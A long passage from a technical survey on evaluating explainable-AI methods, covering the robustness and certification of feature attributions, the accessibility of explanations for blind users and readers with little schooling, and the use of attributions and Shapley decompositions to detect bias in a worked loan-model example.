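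Bayesian optimisation can choose search points better by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to pick the next point. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it with 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A shorter search tends to make a method look more stable, yet methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME, still appeared less stable than gradient methods. When the explanation is differentiable, the tester can follow its gradient towards the worst case, as *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) does for networks that produce their own explanations. All these searches return only lower bounds on the worst case, so a good score may only mean that the search missed a worse one.

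An explanation's stability also depends on the kind of change made to the input. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a study by Pawlicki in which shuffling feature values changed SHAP's explanations more than inserting medians or adding noise did, and stability varied between datasets. A report of a stability score therefore needs to state the type of change, its size and the number of points tried.

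### Certificates from smoothing

An upper bound on how much an explanation can change requires a proof. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) proves such a bound for its own method, EVA. If the model is Lipschitz with constant L, moving the input by a distance r changes EVA's explanation by at most 4L(ε + r), where ε is the radius EVA examines around an input. With L = 1 and ε = r = 0.1, the bound is 0.8. For deep networks, L is often very large or hard to determine.

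Smoothing the explanation avoids the need for L. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME are Lipschitz with a constant equal to the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the spread of the added noise. The number of features doesn't affect this constant. In the ripple example the largest gradient is 2, so the constant is 1/σ. Averaging over the noise shrinks the ripple's part of the gradient by a factor of exp(−(100σ)²/2), which allows us to compare the guarantee with what happens:

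| σ | SmoothGrad at 0 | SmoothGrad at 0.0314 | Actual change | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 1.21 | 3.14 |
| 0.02 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.57 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

The limits are correct but loose. They apply to an average over all possible noise, which a finite number of copies only approximates. Once the limit is tight enough to be useful, the explanation no longer shows the ripple.

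Randomised smoothing, originally a defence for classifiers, gives another kind of guarantee. The tester runs the model on many noisy copies of x and takes the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and the winner has a probability of at least p, no change to x shorter than

R = σ × z(p)

can alter the winner, where z(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Transferring this to explanations took some work. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) calls the bound that an earlier smoothing method gives for attributions too loose to be meaningful, and derives its own by solving an optimisation problem. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats a saliency map as a labelling of pixels, for instance as important or unimportant, and certifies each label separately.

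Certifying a larger radius R takes much more computation. Suppose σ is 0.25 and all 100 noisy runs label a pixel important. We can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, so the formula gives R = 0.375. With 1,000 unanimous runs R rises to 0.62, and with 10,000 to 0.80. These radii are small for images. If a change of length 0.375 is spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 photograph, each value moves by about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The certificate also covers only the smoothed map, and the original map may still be unstable.

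This may be why the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) calls gradient attributions intrinsically fragile and still lists certified attribution as an open question. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes certifying a region of operating conditions in which faithfulness stays above one threshold and instability stays below another. The system abstains outside that region. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases or differ from them only to a limited degree.

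### Stability when a rationale gains features

One test of a rationale is whether the features it names still support the decision when the model is given more of the input. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) calls a rationale hard-stable at radius r if adding up to r further features never changes the prediction. "Steady income" is hard-stable at radius 2 in the loan model, because the bank approves everyone with an income.

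The old default, now back in the example, lowers her score by 0.1. Income alone still scores 0.5, but income with the default scores 0.4, so hard stability fails at radius 1. Soft stability measures how often the decision stays the same, rather than requiring that it never change. At radius 1 there are four sets to check (income alone, or income with one other feature), and three lead to approval, a rate of 0.75. At radius 2, six of the seven sets lead to approval, a rate of 0.86.

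*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) obtains worst-case guarantees of this kind by replacing the classifier with a smoothed version, which randomly drops features and averages the scores over many such masks. If each mask keeps a feature with probability 1/8, a newly added feature affects only the eighth of the masks that keep it, so it can move any class's score by at most 1/8. If the top class leads by 0.8, adding three features can reduce the lead by at most 2 × 3/8 = 0.75, so the prediction holds, but adding four could change it. The model has only an eighth of the available features to work with in each mask, though the paper reports only a small loss of accuracy on image and language models.

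The soft rate needs no such change to the model because a rate, unlike a maximum, can be estimated from random samples with a known margin of error. By a standard inequality, 738 random additions are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the number of features. The rate can differ between explanations that look alike. In one image example in the 2025 paper, LIME and SHAP picked largely overlapping regions but had very different stability rates at radius 2. At a rate of 0.95, one addition in twenty still changes the prediction, and an adversary could search for those additions.

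### Random seeds, settings and retraining

Some methods give different answers when rerun on the same input and model because they sample at random. For example, software often estimates Shapley values from a random selection of orders instead of all of them. In the loan model, income receives 0.3 in half of the orders and 0.5 in the other half, for an average of 0.4. An estimate from one random order is therefore off by 0.1. The typical error falls to 0.02 with 25 orders and 0.01 with 100. Sampling more orders takes more computation, but it can make this kind of instability as small as needed.

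Random variation between runs can also distort the other tests. If explanations from two runs at the same point differ by 0.01, comparing two points that are 0.001 apart can give a Lipschitz ratio of 10 even though the model behaves identically at both. Testers should fix the seed, or first measure how much the explanation varies between runs at the same point.

Explanations also vary with the method's settings. Subhash and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues found image attributions to be highly sensitive to choices such as how much noise SmoothGrad adds. More computation doesn't remove this variation, because each setting gives its own stable result.

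Retraining raises a harder problem, since several models can be equally accurate but use their inputs differently. In the earlier example, a bank's files record income twice, as "salary" and "wages". One training run might produce a model that adds 0.3 for salary, another 0.3 for wages, and a third 0.15 for each. The three models give the same score on every real file. With a baseline of zero, their Shapley attributions for the two fields are (0.3, 0), (0, 0.3) and (0.15, 0.15), and each is correct for its model. A bank that retrains every month could therefore give an applicant a different reason each time, even if its decisions stayed the same.

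To measure this, a tester can retrain the model with several seeds and compute the distance between the explanations for the same input. The randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues uses the same formula, but in that check a large distance is good. With retrained models, a large distance may mean that the method is noisy or that the models work differently. Comparing the models' predictions isn't enough to tell which, as the three loan models show.

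Averaging explanations can hide the differences between them. Subhash and colleagues report that Bykov and colleagues made explanations more robust by adding noise to a model's weights and averaging the resulting explanations. Averaging over the three loan models gives (0.15, 0.15), which fairly summarises what the training data support but wrongly describes the first two models, and the applicant's decision came from only one model.

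A developer can also create such differences on purpose. According to the same survey, Heo and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers to keep the models robust while making their attributions misleading. An auditor who checks only whether the predictions are stable would miss this.

### What robustness costs

Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation has the best possible max-sensitivity. If the bank answers "postcode" to every applicant, the distances between explanations are zero and the top-ranked feature is always the same, but the explanation is useless. A robustness score is therefore useful only alongside a faithfulness score.

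Robustness and faithfulness don't always conflict. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, smoothing reduces both max-sensitivity and infidelity (the squared error of an attribution's predictions of how the model's output will change). On handwritten digits, smoothing lowered the gradient's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10 photographs, sensitivity stayed at 1.15 while infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94.

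Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, study what happens when the aims do conflict. They give each property a loss, where lower is better:

- Faithfulness is the squared distance between the explanation and the gradient.
- Robustness is the squared distance between the explanations of different inputs, with more weight on similar inputs.
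- Smoothness is the squared difference between the attributions of similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, within one explanation.
- Complexity is the sum of the absolute attributions.

They note that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model is linear. Linearity alone is not enough, though. If a model adds 0.3 per unit of income and 0.1 per unit of savings, its gradient is the same everywhere, so one explanation can be both faithful and robust. But making that explanation smoother would bring the two attributions closer together if the features count as similar, and making it less complex would bring both closer to zero.

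Their method, POE, lets the user assign a weight to each loss and then finds the explanation with the smallest weighted total. Applied to the two points of the ripple example, where the gradients are 2 and 0, the same calculation gives:

| Weight on faithfulness | Weight on robustness | Explanations | Faithfulness loss | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 and 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 and 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
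| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.05 and 0.95 | 1.80 | 0.01 |

With all the weight on robustness, any constant is optimal, whether it is 1 or 500.

The experiments also show that smoothing doesn't reliably trade faithfulness for robustness. For a sum of cubes, adding more noise to SmoothGrad made it less faithful but left its robustness unchanged. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over noise with spread δ gives 3x² + 3δ², so every explanation shifts by the same amount and the differences between them don't change. For exponential functions, more noise could worsen both properties, because averaging multiplies every gradient by exp(δ²/2), which also increases the differences between explanations. The Lipschitz guarantee for SmoothGrad doesn't rule this out, since the gradients of these functions have no upper limit.

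POE found better compromises than SmoothGrad, LIME and two methods designed to balance several properties. This is partly because POE directly minimises the losses used to score the methods. Most of the comparisons also used simple functions of three variables. The user still has to choose the weights. Tadesse and colleagues cite a study by Nofshin and colleagues in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but answered what-if questions better with robust ones.

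## Accessibility: whether people can obtain and perceive an explanation

An explanation can be faithful and stable without reaching the person who needs it. The bank might put its reasons for refusing applicants on a page they can't find. Or it might show the reasons in a chart that a blind applicant's screen reader (software that reads a screen aloud or sends it to a braille display) announces only as "image". Both are failures of accessibility, but a test that catches one can easily miss the other.

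### Four meanings of "accessible"

Researchers use the word in at least four senses:

- Available: the people concerned can get hold of the explanation. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* defines accessibility this way.
- Perceivable: disabled people can take the explanation in. Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, mean the removal of barriers for disabled people, and they include barriers to comprehension and participation.
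- Readable: the wording is simple enough for the general public.
- Open to involvement: explanations let people who are not experts take part in developing and improving the model. A 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues uses the word in this sense.

The ambiguity of "accessible" makes the literature hard to search. For *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research*, Nwokoye, Peixoto and colleagues (2024) looked for work on explanations for people with sight loss. Four of the 727 papers they found were relevant. One of the papers they discarded, on video analysis for basketball, used "accessible" to mean affordable.

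### What supports the claim

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* lists accessibility among the properties that can already be formalised and evaluated. Its definition, that an explanation must be "easily, prominently, and adequately available", comes from *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025), which derives five requirements for explanations from European law. The second paper adds that nobody should obstruct access, but that a provider may either publish the information or give it only to interested parties, automatically or on request.

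But Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues also write that their legal requirements, unlike technical ones such as fidelity and robustness, cannot be evaluated quantitatively. Whether an explanation meets them depends on the circumstances. So the source of the definition contradicts the claim, at least if "evaluable" means having clear metrics.

The two papers also disagree about whether accessibility is a property of the explanation itself. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* treats it as one. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues say that it concerns how findable an explanation is, which is not inherent to the explanation and may require something extra, such as a web interface. I think they are right about availability. The sentence "your income was not steady" is available to a loan applicant only if the bank sends it rather than filing it away. The model, the input and the explanation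 are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those three can tell the cases apart.

The other references give the claim no more support. In the table that classifies the properties, the entry for accessibility cites a paper on data governance in health data hubs and another on a consent platform for sharing health data, neither of which is about testing explanations. In the legal audit where the claim appears, the auditor is also the person who needs access. An auditor with a login to the bank's servers could retrieve every explanation even if no applicant could.

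### Measuring availability

Part of accessibility in this sense can still be measured. The coverage metrics that Dembinsky and colleagues collected measure whether a method produces an explanation for every input, but a bank could score perfectly on them and never send anyone the explanations. A more direct test would be to give 200 refused applicants ten minutes to find the reasons for their refusal, using only the bank's ordinary channels. If 150 succeeded, the success rate would be 75%, give or take 6 percentage points.

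The words "prominently" and "adequately" don't specify a time limit or an acceptable success rate, so someone would have to choose both. The overall rate can also be high even if everyone in a small group fails. If 190 of the 200 applicants succeeded, the rate would be 95%, but the ten who failed might be all the blind applicants.

### Web standards applied to a bar chart

For the second sense, procedures exist outside explainable AI. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), currently in version 2.2, which apply to an explanation on a web page as they do to anything else there. Three of the criteria matter most for a chart of attributions:

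- An image that carries information needs a text alternative that serves the same purpose.
- Colour must not be the only visual means of conveying information.
- Text must contrast sufficiently with its background.

The approved applicant with the old default on her record has attributions of 0.4 for income, 0.2 for savings, 0.1 for the postcode and −0.1 for the default. Suppose the bank charts their sizes as four bars drawn from the same left edge, with green for reasons in her favour and red for reasons against. The bars for the postcode and the default are then equally long, and only colour distinguishes them, so the chart fails the second criterion. The bank could fix this by printing plus and minus signs or by drawing the negative bar to the left of a zero line.

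Contrast has an exact formula. W3C defines it as

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

where L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one. Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, so the ratio runs from 1 to 21. Ordinary text needs at least 4.5, and large text needs 3. To get the luminance of a colour, one first converts its red, green and blue values to a scale of light intensity and then adds them with weights of 0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722.

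The grey #777777 has a value of 119 out of 255 in each channel, or 0.467. The conversion ((0.467 + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4 gives a luminance of 0.184. Its contrast on white is 1.05/0.234, or 4.48, which narrowly fails the 4.5 minimum. Whiting's *Understanding and Evaluating WCAG Contrast Requirements* uses #767676, which is one step darker, as an example of a grey that passes.

| Colour of a label on white | Contrast | At least 4.5? |
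|---|---|---|
| Grey #767676 | 4.54 | yes |
| Grey #777777 | 4.48 | no |
| Pure red #FF0000 | 4.00 | no |
| Darker red #E30000 | 4.92 | yes |
| Pure green #00FF00 | 1.37 | no |
| Darker green #008000 | 5.14 | yes |
| Pure blue #0000FF | 8.59 | yes |

The formula is designed to compare only how light or dark two colours are. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains that legibility depends on this difference, which people who can't distinguish certain hues still perceive. The contrast check therefore can't replace the rule about colour. The darker red and darker green in the table are both legible on white, but their contrast with each other is only 1.04. If the bank used them for its bars, someone who confuses red and green might see four bars of the same colour.

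A text alternative for this chart is easy to write: "Income raised your score by 0.4, savings by 0.2 and your postcode by 0.1. An old default lowered it by 0.1." These two sentences contain every number in the chart. Checking a text alternative is harder to automate than checking contrast. Software can detect missing text, but if the bank had written "Bar chart of your result", a person would have to notice that this doesn't serve the same purpose as the chart.

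### What a heatmap loses in words

Choudhury (2026), in *The Perceptual Gap*, notes that charts of feature attributions can be described effectively in text, but heatmaps are harder to describe this way. A heatmap is a saliency map laid over a photograph as colours, and a blind person may be unable to see either the colours or the photograph.

Suppose an attribution map divides a photograph into a grid of 4 × 4 cells, and its text alternative is "The upper left quarter accounts for 60% of the total attribution." This description is true whether the map gives 0.6 to the corner cell and nothing to the other three cells in that quarter, or 0.15 to each of the four. If we read the attributions as forecasts of what happens when a cell is covered, covering the corner should lower the model's score by 0.6 according to the first map and by 0.15 according to the second. A sighted reader would notice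 the difference immediately, but a blind reader could not learn of it from the text alternative.

A reviewer could still reasonably accept the sentence, because WCAG requires a text alternative to serve an equivalent purpose, not to preserve every detail. Listing every value would not serve that purpose. A map with one value per pixel for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 50,176 numbers, which would take almost 14 hours to hear at one per second. WCAG's contrast rules don't cover the map itself. The minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 applies to text, such as the map's legend. A separate minimum of 3 applies to graphics that people need in order to understand the content, but W3C's guidance exempts colour gradients that represent a measurement, such as heat maps.

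Naming objects may be more useful than giving positions, because "the model relied mainly on the dog's head" means more to most people than "upper left". But a person or another model has to decide that the highlighted pixels are the head, and can make mistakes that are not in the heatmap. The sentence would also be the same whether the map highlighted the ears or the muzzle.

Choudhury suggests combining heatmaps with tools such as ImageExplorer, which breaks an image into parts that blind users can examine one at a time. A user could then move from an animal's ears to its muzzle and hear the attribution of each. One could test this by asking users to mark the important cells on a tactile grid and counting how many they get right.

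The gap is smaller for deaf users of models that process sound. Some explanations of these models are already visual, such as spectrograms, which plot the frequencies in a recording over time. Choudhury points out that people without training find spectrograms hard to read, so someone may perceive an explanation without being able to use it.

### Readability formulas

Readability has well-known formulas too. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which Kincaid and colleagues developed for the US Navy in 1975, estimates the number of years of American schooling a reader needs:

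grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The bank's explanation to a refused applicant might be "The bank refused your loan because your income was not steady." This is one sentence with 11 words and 15 syllables, so its grade is 4.29 + 16.09 − 15.59, or about 4.8. Most ten-year-olds should be able to read it. Here it is with two other versions:

| Explanation | Words | Syllables | Grade |
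|---|---|---|---|
| The bank refused your loan because your income was not steady. | 11 | 15 | 4.8 |
| Your application was unsuccessful because the automated assessment could not verify regular employment income. | 14 | 33 | 17.7 |
| Your f of x fell as the C term went to nil. | 12 | 12 | 0.9 |

The formula correctly rates the first version as easier to read than the second, and a bank could use it to catch official language of this kind. But it measures only the length of words and sentences, so it gives the best score to the third version, which no applicant would understand. Reversing the order of the words in the first sentence wouldn't change its grade, and neither would replacing "income" with "pension", even if the applicant has never had a pension. A low grade shows that the text avoids one common obstacle, long words and sentences, but someone has to ask the applicant to find out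 whether she understands the reason.

### Studies with blind and low-vision users

Very few researchers have asked disabled people about explanations. Choudhury searched four major accessibility and human–computer interaction venues. Of the 1,092 papers that mentioned machine learning as well as accessibility or disability, 147 also used a word like "explainable", and a manual check found only five relevant. Five more came from other sources.

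Peixoto and colleagues reviewed 79 studies, published between 2019 and 2024, in which users evaluated explanations. Three discussed accessibility, mainly colours suitable for colour-blind people. One of these included participants who reported some visual impairment. They rated how much it affected their vision, and the researchers said they could not identify any bias due to it. None of the other studies included anyone with sight loss or another disability. This matters for the user studies behind SHAP and LIME, the two most common methods in the review, because both usually present their results as charts.

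Peixoto and colleagues then built a prototype that predicts road traffic and explains its predictions with LIME and SHAP, each in a simplified and a detailed version. They tested it with several screen readers. Six accessibility experts tried it first, and their main recommendation was to put descriptive text beside each chart. Ten people with sight loss signed up for the user session, but only four came, and one had to leave because of technical problems. Of the remaining three, two were blind and one had low vision.

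All three participants said the simplified explanations gave a better overall understanding, although the detailed ones contained more information. One struggled to understand the detailed SHAP explanation even with the added description. Another could read the table in the detailed LIME explanation but said its significance was often unclear to people who are completely blind. They found it hard to picture a table even when the software read the row headers aloud, and preferred paragraphs or short points.

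Three people can reveal a problem but can't show how common it is. The session also collected opinions and did not test what the participants had learned from the explanations, so their preference for simplified versions may not mean that those versions conveyed more. The descriptive text for the simplified LIME chart explains that a higher bar means a more important feature, but it doesn't state how high any of the bars are. The text for the detailed SHAP chart tells readers to observe whether a feature's values go with positive or negative SHAP values, which a blind reader can't see. A program that checks only whether a description exists would accept both texts.

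*Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Decision Making* (Pandey, Zaman and Peixoto, 2025) lists similar faults from sessions with disabled people: poor contrast, inaccessible tables and missing descriptions. The Canadian National Institute for the Blind produced the report for Accessibility Standards Canada. The agreement is weak confirmation, since the two publications share authors. The report also recommends supplementing existing tools for assessing explanation quality with evaluations of accessibility.

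*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with six screen-reader users in the United States about generative AI tools, including apps that describe photographs. The participants preferred conversational explanations because they could ask about one object instead of listening to a description of the whole scene. One participant wanted a short description first, with an option to hear more.

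Conversation makes information easier to obtain but not more reliable. One participant liked being able to ask whether a shirt was really red and hearing that, on a closer look, it was maroon. The model may have changed its answer because the question expressed doubt, not because it processed the image differently. Choudhury describes colour as a detail that blind people may find hard or impossible to verify with their other senses, so this participant would have had little chance of noticing a wrong answer.

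The participants had also developed their own ways of checking the apps' descriptions. One scanned the barcode on a can and compared the result with the app's description. Another photographed an object from three or four angles and believed the app if it said "bottle" three times. If the app is wrong about one photograph in five and its errors are independent, three wrong answers in a row should happen less than 1% of the time. But if the object's unusual shape confuses the model, all three answers may be wrong for the same reason. These strategies test the output, not an explanation of it. They may also become less useful as people delegate tasks to AI agents because, as Sakib and colleagues point out, a user can't photograph an agent's scheduling decision from several angles.

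When an app made a mistake, participants often blamed their own lighting or camera position. A sighted user could see that the photograph was fine. Sakib and colleagues therefore recommend that explanations distinguish a poor photograph from an error by the model. Neither WCAG nor a readability formula covers this requirement on an explanation's content.

### How much of the claim holds

I know of no agreed test for the fourth sense, the involvement of people who aren't experts. One could count the changes to a model that such people proposed after seeing explanations, but the number would depend at least as much on whether the developers listened. Involvement can also be partial. Disabled people helped to collect the data for VizWiz, a dataset of images for training description models, but Choudhury notes that people without disabilities wrote the labels and captions.

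The claim that accessibility can be formalised and evaluated is therefore most defensible for perceivability, but *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* defines accessibility in a different sense. WCAG sets a pass mark for contrast, which few tests of faithfulness or robustness have. An auditor could use WCAG today to reject the bank's red and green chart, but would have to invent a test of whether refused applicants can obtain the chart.

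## Using explanations to detect bias in a model

An applicant may get a clear explanation of a loan decision without learning whether the bank would have approved her if she belonged to another group. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* claims that bias detection can already be formalised and evaluated, but defines it in one line, as helping to identify biases in data, representations or decision rules. To find a bias in the usual sense, someone has to establish that a model's outputs differ between groups, how the difference arises, and whether it is wrong. A test can establish one of these without establishing the others.

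### Measuring a disparity without an explanation

Fairness metrics compare how a model treats groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race on which the law restricts discrimination. Three definitions matter most here:

- Demographic parity requires the model's output to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. For a lender, this means approving the same share of every group.
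- Equalised odds requires the same independence among people with the same true outcome. The lender must approve equal shares of each group's good payers, and equal shares of its bad payers.
- Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's output would have been the same if she had belonged to another group and everything that group membership influences had changed with it.

Suppose group membership is not an input to the loan model, but 80% of Group 1 and only 20% of Group 2 live in the favoured postcode. In both groups, half the people have a steady income, half have savings, and income, savings and postcode are independent. Suppose also that everyone with a steady income would repay a loan and nobody else would.

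| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Approved at a threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Approved at a threshold of 0.6 | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Good payers approved at 0.6 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

The gap in mean scores is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06. At the bank's usual threshold of 0.5, this gap doesn't affect decisions, because they depend only on income, though it would matter if the bank set interest rates by score. At a threshold of 0.6, applicants with an income but no savings need the favoured postcode to be approved, and the same scores produce a gap of 15 percentage points in approvals. Anyone reporting a disparity therefore has to say which output they compared.

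The metrics can also conflict. If 60% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2 would repay, a bank that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy equalised odds but miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points.

Counterfactual fairness is harder to check because it depends on what causes what. If group membership affects where people live, a woman in Group 2 who lives outside the favoured postcode might have lived inside it as a member of Group 1 and scored 0.1 more. Even if group membership causes the whole difference in postcodes, the percentages only show that between 75% and 100% of people like her would have done so. If group and postcode instead have a common cause, such as where her grandparents settled, changing her group alone would not change her score.

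None of these calculations uses an explanation. Demographic parity needs the model's outputs and people's group membership. Equalised odds also needs the true outcomes, which a bank rarely has for the people it refused. *Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024) discusses COMPAS, a tool that many US jurisdictions use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, had tested it for predictive parity, which compares how often people with the same prediction go on to reoffend in each group. Journalists at ProPublica tested it for equalised odds and found that it did not meet this standard. They were able to run the test even though the model was proprietary and its predictions came without explanations.

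A disparity is therefore testable today, once someone has chosen the metric. With 1,000 applicants from each group, an estimate of the 15-point gap would be accurate to about 4 points. An explanation could add where the gap comes from, which in this case is the postcode and not income or savings.

### Reading the attribution of the protected attribute

The simplest way to look for bias is to compute feature attributions and check the values for sex or race. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found that many use LIME or SHAP this way. Some articles define a model as fair if it doesn't explicitly use protected features. Others treat a low attribution as a guarantee of demographic parity.

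This test fails on the loan model. Group membership isn't an input, so its attribution is zero, but the groups' mean scores still differ by 0.06 because the postcode acts as a proxy, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. Researchers call this redundant encoding. A high attribution can also mislead. If the bank added 0.06 to the score of everyone in Group 2, both groups would average 0.53, which satisfies parity of mean scores, but group membership would now have a clear attribution. Deck and colleagues conclude in their survey that low importance of a protected feature is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness.

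A related test is to look for pairs of people who differ only in the protected attribute and get different outputs. This works when the attribute is in the input, as in Mayne and colleagues' car dilemma, where swapping the men and women changed GPT-5.2's decision. The test can't find such pairs for the loan model, because its input has no field for group membership.

### Splitting a disparity among the features

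Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, changed the quantity to explain. Instead of dividing one applicant's score among the features, they divide the gap between the groups. They still use Shapley values, but the value of a set of features S becomes

v(S) = mean score of Group 1 − mean score of Group 2, when only the features in S keep their own group's values

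Features outside S take values drawn at random from all applicants. The gap v(S) is 0 when S is empty, because the groups then look alike, and the full 0.06 when S contains every feature. In the loan model, income and savings have the same distribution in both groups, so v(S) is 0.06 whenever S contains the postcode and 0 otherwise. The postcode therefore gets all of the 0.06 whatever order the features are added in, and income and savings get none. The decomposition shows that the gap arises through the postcode, which the attribution of the protected attribute did not show.

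The method also shows how features can offset each other. If the bank adds 0.06 to Group 2's scores, the postcode still contributes 0.06 to the gap, group membership contributes −0.06, and the total is 0. Begley and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. After they corrected the model for demographic parity between the sexes, the effects of sex and relationship, a feature that records a person's role in the household, almost exactly offset those of marital status and other features.

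Their other experiment on these data closely matches the loan example. They compared the original model with a version whose output didn't depend on sex. The parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the two models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases. The contribution of sex dropped to zero, while those of marital status and relationship rose. An auditor who looked only at the contribution of sex would have reported a large improvement, even though the parity gap had barely changed.

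Nobody can lower the sum of the contributions without reducing the disparity, so Begley and colleagues regard the sum rule as a safeguard. But the sum is the parity gap, which an auditor can measure without Shapley values, and the rule doesn't guarantee that the individual contributions identify the route by which the disparity arises.

The contributions also depend on how the method fills in the missing features. Begley and colleagues draw them from everyone, but they remark that drawing them from people who share the known values would be more natural. Suppose the bank's file lists group membership and the model ignores it. Under this alternative, either the postcode or the group alone reveals the whole gap in average scores, so each gets a contribution of 0.03. This way of filling in features can therefore give credit to a field that the model ignores, as it can in attributions for a single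 applicant.

Features can also influence one another. If members of Group 2 have less access to well-paid work and so can't afford the favoured postcode, a feature decomposition still attributes the effect of the postcode term to postcode and doesn't show that the disadvantage began earlier. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes a framework, FACTS, that divides the disparity among causal paths from the protected attribute to the outcome instead of among features. It could distinguish the influence of group on postcode through work from a direct influence of group on postcode. FACTS requires a causal diagram, which the auditor has to justify separately. Deck and colleagues point out that such diagrams rest on strong assumptions, and cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that the supposed effects of an attribute like sex are part of what the attribute means socially.

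### Testing whether the difference is due to chance

With few applicants, a gap in mean scores may be due to chance. Suppose the auditor has 50 people from each group. The expected gap of 0.06 is only 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. The postcode's attributions average 0.08 in Group 1 and 0.02 in Group 2. This difference is also 0.06, but it is 7.5 times its standard error. The test on attributions is more sensitive because it leaves out the large variation in scores that comes from income and savings. However, an auditor who tests the attributions of 100 features at the usual 5% level should expect about five false alarms if none of them really differs between the groups.

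In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) use Shapley values both to define unfairness, under standard group criteria, and to explain it. They derive a formal statistical test for the overall unfairness and for the features behind it. The test uses a large-sample approximation, which takes less computation than the usual bootstrap tests, which resample the data many times. On census income data, they report that age, working hours and marital status generate gender unfairness.

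The test can show that working hours contribute to the gap between men's and women's predicted incomes by more than chance would explain. It can't show why women in the data work fewer paid hours, or whether an employer, a family or the survey is responsible, so "generate" is a strong word for such a result.

### Comparing counterfactual explanations between groups

Counterfactual explanations can also be used to compare how much refused people in each group would have to change to be approved. Deck and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues and by Karimi and colleagues on the fairness of recourse, meaning the options people have for reversing a decision. One way to measure this fairness is to compare how far refused people in each group are from the decision boundary. These distances can differ between groups in ways that conventional metrics don't reflect.

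In the loan model with a threshold of 0.6, an applicant who lacks all three of income, savings and postcode needs two changes to be approved, and every other refused applicant needs one. Among refused applicants, 9% in Group 1 and 29% in Group 2 need two changes. Group 2 has more refusals, and its refused applicants are also further from approval on average.

This result depends on treating every change as equally difficult, although moving house may be much harder than building up savings. If we instead measure how far people's scores fall short, the groups differ even at the threshold of 0.5, where approval rates are equal. The average shortfall is 0.17 in Group 1 and 0.23 in Group 2. But every refused applicant at that threshold needs only a steady income to be approved, so the larger shortfall makes no practical difference. The comparison is therefore only as reliable as the measure of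 difficulty, which we have to choose ourselves because no formula supplies it.

### Planting a cue that the tester doesn't know about

In the loan example, the auditor can see that the postcode is one of three inputs. An image model has no such list, and its proxy might be a scanner's label or the sharpness of the background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations reveal such proxies to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

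The researchers planted three cues in training images: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with one class, so that a model could learn to use it as a shortcut. The images were hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how often it switched to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for all cues and classes. The experiment is informative because this check establishes what each model relies on before anyone looks at an explanation.

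They then compared saliency maps with the ideal answer, a map that highlights only the cue. A similarity of 1 means that two maps are identical. For the hospital tag, the scores were:

| Method | Bone age, model uses tag | Bone age, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
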